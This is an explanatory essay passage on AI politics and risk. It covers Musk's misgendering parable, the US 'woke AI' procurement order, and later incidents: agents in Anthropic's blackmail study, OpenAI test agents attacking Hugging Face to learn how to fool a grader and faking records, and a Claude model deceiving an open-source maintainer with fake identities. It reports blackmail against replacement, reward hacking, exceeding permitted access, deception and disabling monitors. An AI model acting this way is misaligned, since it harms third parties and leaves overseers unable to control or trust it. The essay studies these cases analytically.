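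People who worry about human extinction use the phrase "existential threat," but here it refers to a threat to a chatbot's accuracy. The order does not contain Musk's parable. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* reports that two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, designed the order. They may have heard Musk's version, but the documents show only that he and the order used the same anecdote.

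### A rule is not a goal

Musk's conclusion follows from his premise, since a very powerful machine whose only goal was to reduce the number of misgenderings would have a reason to remove the people who commit them. But Gemini's answer does not support the premise. A model that refuses an act whatever the consequences is following a fixed rule about its own conduct, or recommending one to others, whereas a maximizer would perform any act that produced a better total.

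Three imaginary machines help show the difference. The first follows a rule never to misgender anyone. The second is designed to minimize misgendering worldwide, and the third weighs every kind of harm.

| Choice | Fixed rule | Fewest misgenderings | All harms weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgender one person to stop a war that would kill everyone | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |
| Misgender one person to prevent 1,000 other misgenderings | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
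| Kill everyone so that nobody can be misgendered | Has no reason to | Agrees | Refuses |

In the first row, the second machine refuses because the survivors would go on misgendering one another if it prevented the war, whereas the war would reduce the number of misgenderings to zero. So a rule-follower and Musk's exterminator give the same answer to the question that Gemini's users asked. Their answers to the other two questions would differ.

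Musk's retelling also changed the question. In February 2024, the question was whether someone should misgender Jenner to prevent a nuclear war. In October 2025, Musk said that ChatGPT and Gemini, if asked which was worse, would say misgendering Jenner was worse than thermonuclear war. People can refuse to do something without thinking it is worse than the alternative. For example, a surgeon can refuse to kill one patient to provide organs for five others without thinking that one death is worse than five.

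Gemini's answer was still bad. Most people would break a rule of politeness to save the world, and a model that advises otherwise has applied the rule far beyond its purpose. Such a model is dangerous because it fails to act when it should, but it has no motive to seize power. Developers also have good reasons to want some fixed rules. A user who claims the world will end unless a chatbot explains how to make nerve gas is far more likely to be tricking it than preventing a war. Hamilton's drone also needed a fixed rule against killing its operator, but it had only a penalty for doing so.

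Musk's remedy is an AI that is "maximally truth-seeking". But instrumental convergence applies to that goal as much as to any other, so by the logic of his own parable such an AI would not be safe. Accurate beliefs also do not give an AI good goals, since even a paperclip maximizer would need accurate beliefs about steel to make paperclips. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls his ideas about alignment "confused at best". He is right that honesty matters, since people could at least ask an honest machine what it was planning.

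### What can one answer show?

Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators", but his company's chatbot, Grok, made the same mistake. The Daily Dot reported that when the fact-checker Robert Graham put the question to Grok, it replied that one should not misgender Jenner "or anyone else" to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Other users got longer, more nuanced answers that still opposed misgendering. Musk had promoted Grok as an anti-woke chatbot, so the answer is very unlikely to have reflected his values. Grok may have learned it from text written by other chatbots. The year before, it had told some users to contact OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

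In February 2026 Christopher Stanley, a security engineer at X, asked three chatbots whether they would misgender Jenner if that were the only way to stop the apocalypse, and limited them to one word. Gemini and ChatGPT answered no and Grok answered yes. Stanley thought this mattered because governments were building AI into their systems. The Western Journal's *Chilling* went much further, claiming in its headline that two AIs were "willing to slaughter" everyone with traditional values. The two chatbots had declined to say something rude in a question about an imaginary war, and had not been asked to kill anyone. The one-word limit also kept them from qualifying their answers.

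Grok's new answer might reflect a broad change in its training or a correction to that one reply. The previous summer, Gizmodo had described the question as a litmus test among Trump's supporters. A developer can correct the answer to a well-known question without changing anything else, so that answer is a poor guide to the model's other behavior. Tests that let a model act are more informative. In the experiments on o3, the model kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted, which is a reason to doubt that any single reply reveals a settled ranking of values.

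### The case for the order and the case against

The complaint about Gemini's pictures is much stronger than the complaint about nuclear war. In the discussion of *The Gemini Incident Continues*, also on LessWrong, one reader stressed that somebody had intentionally changed users' prompts before they reached the model. A person who asked for a German soldier of 1943 therefore got a picture of something else, without knowing that the request had been edited. Google conceded that the results had "missed the mark". Millions of people who get information from a model have a fair claim to know about instructions like these.

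Part of the order addresses this problem well. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. If Google had published its instruction about diversity, somebody would probably have spotted the flaw before the model produced the images of Vikings.

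Supporters can also point to newer evidence of a political lean. SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning view alone. These results depend on who decides what counts as left-leaning, and they do not show that developers intended the lean. If the lean comes from the models' training text, the ban on intentional encoding would not apply to it.

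Critics object that the order targets bias in only one direction. Sacks told reporters that of the ideologies it was aimed at, "really DEI is the main one". Gizmodo listed biases that the order leaves out, including models that attribute negative qualities to users of African American Vernacular English and image generators that draw prisoners as Black. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that a model should not incorporate, although a program can discriminate statistically without any ideology, as the hospital program did. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own purposes.

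The government's treatment of Grok gives this objection some force, because a rule that spares a favoured vendor is not neutral in practice. In July 2025, the month of the order, Grok called itself MechaHitler and spread antisemitic conspiracy theories, and its maker, xAI, won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI won similar contracts. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) approved of the order's aims but reported that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok after civil society groups had sent the White House examples of its Holocaust denial and claims of "white genocide".

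### What the order requires

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. New contracts must include these principles, and a vendor that fails to correct a breach can be charged the cost of removing its model. The order applies only to federal purchases.

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It repeated the neutrality principle but dropped the words "such as DEI". Vought told agencies to obtain each vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask for system prompts or the results of bias tests, such as tests that use matching questions about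 opposing political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems, where a model's answers about nuclear war would matter most, but encourages agencies to apply it there too.

Hickok found the guidance weak because vendors evaluate themselves, users' complaints may go only to the vendor, and agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Vendors worried that the requirements would be too strict. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, told the General Services Administration (GSA) that models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee perfect accuracy, and asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts.

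The vendors got most of what they wanted from the GSA, which buys for much of the government. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final contract clause removed most references to the principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. It sets a standard of "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from one procurement scholar's reaction. It also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought officials could still pressure a vendor, though less easily than under earlier drafts.

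The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from the GSA's normal regulations, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that formal rulemaking has yet to follow. The original principles still apply at the Pentagon. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon told its buyers a day later that compliance with the principles was mandatory and supplied contract language to enforce them.

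### When safety sounds like censorship

Musk uses "AI safety" to mean nearly the opposite of what many companies mean by it. In his February 2025 interview he feared an omnipotent "woke nanny AI", so for him the rules that companies add to make chatbots inoffensive are a hazard. Developers have encouraged this reading by using the same training methods and filters to stop a model insulting people and to stop it helping with a biological weapon, and by calling both safety. Douthat described users who asked Gemini for a Norman Rockwell picture and got a lecture on "harmful stereotypes". Someone who has had that experience may expect the next safety announcement to bring more such lectures.

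Official documents also mix safety with political bias. Vought's guidance includes "content moderation and safety filters" among the things an agency may ask about when it checks a model for bias, and leaves the agency to decide which filters are political. The GSA clause lists safety and ideological content together as things to test. But it also requires vendors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, which suggests the government wants to keep them. By then the American and British governments had removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

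The "woke" label did the most damage in a dispute over military use of AI. Early in 2026, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits. According to SUN MEDIA, Trump called the company radical left and woke and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon listed it as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. The same label was also used for instructions to draw diverse Vikings, which have little in common with limits on military use.

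This is the best evidence that the association did harm, because a company lost government business for a time over limits it had set on the use of its models. It does not show that anyone abandoned a policy on catastrophic risk because "safety" had come to sound like censorship, and a fair amount of evidence suggests otherwise. In 2023 Musk called wokeness "fundamentally anti-human" but also wanted regulatory oversight of AI. The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* reports that he compared AI to nuclear weapons. *Joe Rogan on AI safety* describes how Rogan, who gave Musk's parable its largest audience, was appalled by a proposal to ban AI regulation for ten years. Even The Western Journal's commentary ended with a demand for regulation to keep AI away from weapons and national defence.

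The administration that wrote the order has also acted on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2026, Trump created a voluntary process for reviewing the national security risks of advanced systems before their release (Williams, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported a further order in September, which the vice president presented as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. Voluntary measures are weak evidence of strong support, but the administration would have had little reason to adopt them if it took every warning about AI as a demand for censorship.

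## What do the stories explain about cyber harm?

Unlike chatbots that only answer questions, AI agents can take actions. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. By then, writers on computer security had been using stories about misaligned AI for at least five years.

### Midas, the genie and the tax code

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system. By this definition, people can hack anything that has rules. A typo in the 2017 American tax law gave bereaved military families surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but it was a bug rather than a hack because nobody could profit from it. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" is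 a hack that lets companies move profits through Ireland and the Netherlands to places with little or no tax. So is the theft of data on 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, which Schneier attributes to the Chinese military.

Schneier put specification gaming under the same heading. In one of his examples, a robot vacuum cleaner that was rewarded for not setting off its bumper sensors learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. He wrote that King Midas "programmed the wrong goal into the system", and that nobody can outsmart a genie because people never state everything they want. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't tell the friend not to snatch it from a stranger.

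The vacuum cleaner and the tax lawyer both find something that the rules allow and the designer did not foresee, and a system that is good at finding one kind of loophole may well be good at finding others. This comparison let Schneier predict that an AI might hack something without being told to, at a time when most examples of reward hacking came from simulations.

But Schneier's broad use of "hack" blurs who is attacking whom. The vacuum cleaner acted against its own programmer's intentions, whereas an outsider deliberately stole Equifax's data. Schneier did distinguish AIs that are instructed to hack from AIs that hack inadvertently, and he thought the second kind more dangerous because people might never find out. Later in the essay, though, he wrote that the hacks he described "will be perpetrated by the powerful against us". That fits a corporation that sets an AI to work on the tax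 code, but not a system that hacks against its owner's interests. His shorter version for Wired, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), opens with "crafty genies" and leaves out the distinction.

A government can prosecute or sanction a person who uses AI to attack a bank, but correcting the vacuum cleaner's behavior requires its programmer to change what it learns.

### The model as an insider threat

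AI research has also borrowed from security, where an "insider threat" is an employee or contractor who abuses access their organization gave them. Anthropic applied the term to AI models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the study that includes the blackmail experiment CNAS describes.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and gave each a harmless business goal. The test scenarios then included information that the company planned to replace the model, or that the company's new goals conflicted with the one the model had been given. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Explicit instructions not to do these things reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

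Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic partly agreed. The models had few other options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use. The models may have been finishing a story whose ending they recognized, but one result counts against this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had only been playing a part, it would presumably have blackmailed more often when it thought the scenario was a test. But a model that suspects its character is being tested also has a reason to behave well, so the percentages cannot show how often models would resort to blackmail at a real company.

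The comparison with insiders suggests some sensible precautions. Companies already limit what each employee can access, require a second signature for large payments and keep logs, and these measures work whatever the employee's motive. They restrict power and make correction easier, so they address two of the five premises without requiring anyone to determine a model's goals. The comparison is less useful for explaining causes. A disloyal employee may have debts or a grievance, and their colleagues are probably honest, whereas copies of a model share the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

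### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

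Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on a shared server. OpenAI wants future models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

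OpenAI first said in July that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get secret information they could use to cheat. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the right answers, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. The agents expected the automatic grader to check whether they had come by the flag honestly, and they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

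This is misalignment of the reward-seeking kind that the experiments on o3 had measured. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit certain flaws, but many of the agents were trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced the cheating, though OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what happened later.

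Schneier had written that an AI would cheat because it lacks any concept of cheating. These agents could at least put the concept into words. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents that attacked understood the request and did something else, as o3 did when a user asked it for an odd number.

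Even so, in later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. With so many agents, that may still leave too many attempts. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70%. One success would be enough, because that agent could post the route for the others.

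Ordinary security flaws and lapses that any attacker could use also played a part. The agents found Hugging Face users' passwords and keys exposed on the public internet. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a system open to anyone online, and the agents used it as a base. OpenAI had also left its monitors off during the test. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

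Of the five premises, the wrong goal, strong optimization and broad planning are plainly present. Resistance to correction is present only weakly. When OpenAI's repairs to the server happened to erase an earlier message board, agents set up a new one within days. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contain small fakes. But Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, and no published account describes them resisting shutdown. Their power was considerable but temporary. They gained administrator control over parts of both companies' systems and lost it once people intervened.

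The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. They relied heavily on AI to read transcripts too long for people to finish. They took no payment, and they state that, except where the report notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions.

### An attack on a real software project

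Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

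In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

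Mythos 5 was trying to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and turned off Anthropic's filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

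Whether the AI knew that its targets were real people matters more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models got into real computers during tests, and a later assessment refers to four. A review of 9.2 million flagged transcripts found no other incident as serious. In the reported incidents, Claude was working from false information. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The school at Minab was also a case of accurate work based on a false record, and the remedy is similar.

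A mistaken belief does not seem to be enough to explain AISI's case. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but stated more often that they were in a test, so they may have behaved better partly because they thought they were being tested.

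This was also misalignment, and it shares the first three premises with the Hugging Face attack. Editing the posts was a small act of resistance, though the agent did not try to escape AISI's systems. It also lacked the power to succeed, and one careful volunteer stopped it. Schneier had expected the ambiguity of human affairs to protect them from AI hackers for some time, but this agent targeted human trust directly.

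The two incidents weaken the complaint that researchers have to stage misalignment to see it, since nobody scripted an agent to pester a volunteer. In March 2026, CNAS judged that models had misbehaved more severely in experiments than in actual use, but by August the experiments had victims outside the laboratory. Both incidents still happened during tests, with safeguards off and tasks that were hard or impossible. They also do not support the self-preservation described in *Agentic Misalignment*, because these agents were pursuing a result rather than trying to avoid replacement.

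### A theft and two software flaws

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool belonging to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacking of the tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI.

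The theft was misuse. People chose the target, made the plan and took the money, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the tool had any aim of its own. The term "insider threat" could mislead, because the tool was more like a clerk fooled by a caller than a disloyal employee. A company that thought the tool was disloyal might retrain it to have better values, when it would do better to limit what the tool can do on anyone's orders.

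That same month, on 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws got out early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, SC Media UK had found successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

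This was ordinary insecurity. People wrote the flawed code, and the models that found the flaws were doing what their users wanted. It could have become misuse if criminals had found the flaws first. Schneier's essay is strongest on cases like this, and its argument about old code does not depend on the stories of Midas or the genie. He predicted that AI would find software flaws in large numbers, that this would eventually favour defenders, and that the transition would be dangerous because so much old code is already in use.

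The table scores the part that the AI system played in each case, leaving out the people involved.

| Case | Cause | Wrong goal | Strong optimization | Broad planning | Resistance to correction | Power to prevail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Misalignment, helped by insecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | Misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
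| Binance theft | Misuse | No | No | No | No | No |
| PHP flaws | Ordinary insecurity | No | No | No | No | No |

### Genie, warning shot or negligence?

Nine months before the Hugging Face attack, Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) described AI agents as "genies at scale" and argued that the real danger was "AI doing exactly what we ask". Its evidence included unnamed "military simulations" in which drones might disable their communication links. That sounds very much like the story told by Colonel Hamilton, who had explained two years earlier that no simulation took place.

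Axios read the break-in similarly, writing that it showed how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives. The Californian broadcaster KQED was more exact: "The models were told to hack. They were not told to leave the building". An agent that did exactly what OpenAI asked would have attacked the program it was given and reported failure when that proved impossible. Excessive obedience is therefore a poor description of this case, though Brookings' advice to write incident-reporting rules and test agents before release is sound either way.

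OpenAI used a different image, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The press repeated the phrase, including in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot "and might be the last one we get". People who study catastrophic risk use the phrase for a small disaster that alerts everyone to a larger one. It fairly describes what OpenAI learned, but it is slightly odd for Hugging Face, which was hit, because a warning shot is meant to miss. The phrase also applies the lesson to the whole industry and directs attention to future systems, although some of the questions are about what one company did in June.

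The consultancy Forrester, which promotes its own framework for securing AI agents, and a growing number of state governments treated the event as a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on OpenAI's technical report, in which the company admits that it missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states blamed inadequate safeguards and oversight. OpenAI had kept the experimental model in-house, and the danger came from testing it, but the coalition says OpenAI "released" it, which makes it sound like a faulty product.

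California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition, deceiving the public about its safeguards and being a public nuisance. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and restitution for people and organizations that lost money. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits it made from the risky practices.

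Bonta's case depends on the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Yet the complaint also states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two claims can both be true, because a company can foresee that its models may cause harm without being able to predict exactly what they will do. OpenAI could not have known that its agents would attack Hugging Face to study a grader, but it had seen them cheat and had seen them reach the internet. The Third Way memo was wrong to treat dangerous behaviour by AI agents as unforeseeable.

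OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", and that it takes misalignment seriously. The word "misalignment" works as a partial defence here because it suggests an unsolved scientific problem for which nobody in particular is to blame, whereas leaving the monitors off is a decision. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic and AISI had incidents of their own that summer, but it doesn't address the charge about missed warnings. No court has yet ruled on any of this, and most of what the public knows about the lapses comes from OpenAI's own report.

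The complaint also borrows a term from the literature on catastrophe. It alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, and it calls these "loss-of-control incidents". Writers on catastrophic risk use "loss of control" for the worse situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although it took more than a week to notice what they were doing. More than 80 temporary failures of control are serious, but a reader who knows the phrase from discussions of human extinction could easily think the complaint means that OpenAI could not regain control.

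### Can one incident be both?

For Hugging Face, the attack was a familiar kind of security incident, in which someone was using stolen credentials and software flaws to get at its data. Its staff detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. They did not need to know whether the attack came from a criminal, a government or a benchmark test that had gone wrong, and the same defences would have worked against all three.

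The two cases differ in what remains to be done afterwards. Once the PHP maintainers had released their repairs, websites only had to install them. Closing the holes that OpenAI's agents used blocks those routes, but the tendency to look for routes comes from training and stays in the model. That is why researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have the worst ones investigated for the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives, which an ordinary security review would not cover.

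So an incident can be routine for its victim and still be evidence about loss of control, provided that the AI system's own aims helped cause it. The Binance theft is not such evidence, although it cost far more than the other three cases are known to have cost. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that agents can acquire a goal nobody chose and pursue it together for days by means nobody approved, but much weaker evidence that they would resist being stopped. A later report by OpenAI may matter more on that point. Boone notes that the company disclosed in October that agents working inside it had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

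The categories may also become harder to tell apart. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents to attack companies in the same way its own agents did, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Such an attack would be misuse, even if every step looked the same to the victim. Investigators would need the agents' instructions and records to tell whether the agents had exceeded their instructions, and some of the agents in July had already been learning to fake such records.

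## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Legislators, funders and editors have to decide which AI harms deserve their time. Many critics say that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers) has skewed those decisions at the expense of people whom AI is already hurting.

### The case against doomsday talk

The argument became prominent in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought doomsday stories make AI look all-powerful, so nations race to build it, investors put in more money and the case for regulation weakens. They also thought the stories let a small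 group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and crowd out everybody else.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru called warnings of an existential threat a diversion, and said that some of the people making them had put a great deal of money into AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians can use distant dangers to hide their failure to deal with present ones. Writers concerned with poorer countries object that the fears of wealthy countries come first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a complaint that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it does not dismiss existential risk.

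Parables about misaligned AI are relevant to this debate because they are so easy to retell. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books like Bostrom's, but warned that a danger that is simple to talk about may not be the greatest one.

### Four alleged effects

Critics mostly made this case in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated it as a formal argument and then tried to refute it. One premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The other premise is that these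 effects distract from real harms. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's total. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT caused both the surge in investment and the alarm about catastrophe. The timing fits their view, since ChatGPT came out months before the best-known warnings. They add that investors' money could also pay for work on present problems.

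Executives are prominent in policy debates too, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies gained similar influence by playing down the risks of their products. A wealthy industry can evidently gain influence without warning of catastrophe. Such warnings may still have given AI executives some extra influence, for instance by making them look like the only people who understood the danger.

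There is little evidence on either side about how companies steer discussion. When Gemini produced its inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that companies care about immediate harm to their brands. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Two episodes cannot show how a whole industry talks, and a company can fix an embarrassing product while still preferring that legislators discuss superintelligence.

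A stronger reply to the claim of distraction is that politicians had not abandoned present harms, at least up to 2024. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the remaining premise, arguing that attention to one worry need not reduce attention to another. They cite evidence from 2023 that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organizations held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose. They concede that some distraction may occur. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend months cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work useless.

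The figures on searches and funding address only part of the charge. If a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms, and then adds five about extinction, readers still get the original ten, but the share of coverage about present harms falls from 100% to 67%. The totals also don't show whether the editor would otherwise have run 15 stories about present harms. Critics who say that attention to present harms fell are probably wrong, but nobody has properly tested the claim that it would have risen further without the talk of extinction.

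### What headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

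Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. People who read the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

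The table shows how those ratings changed. An adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
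| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

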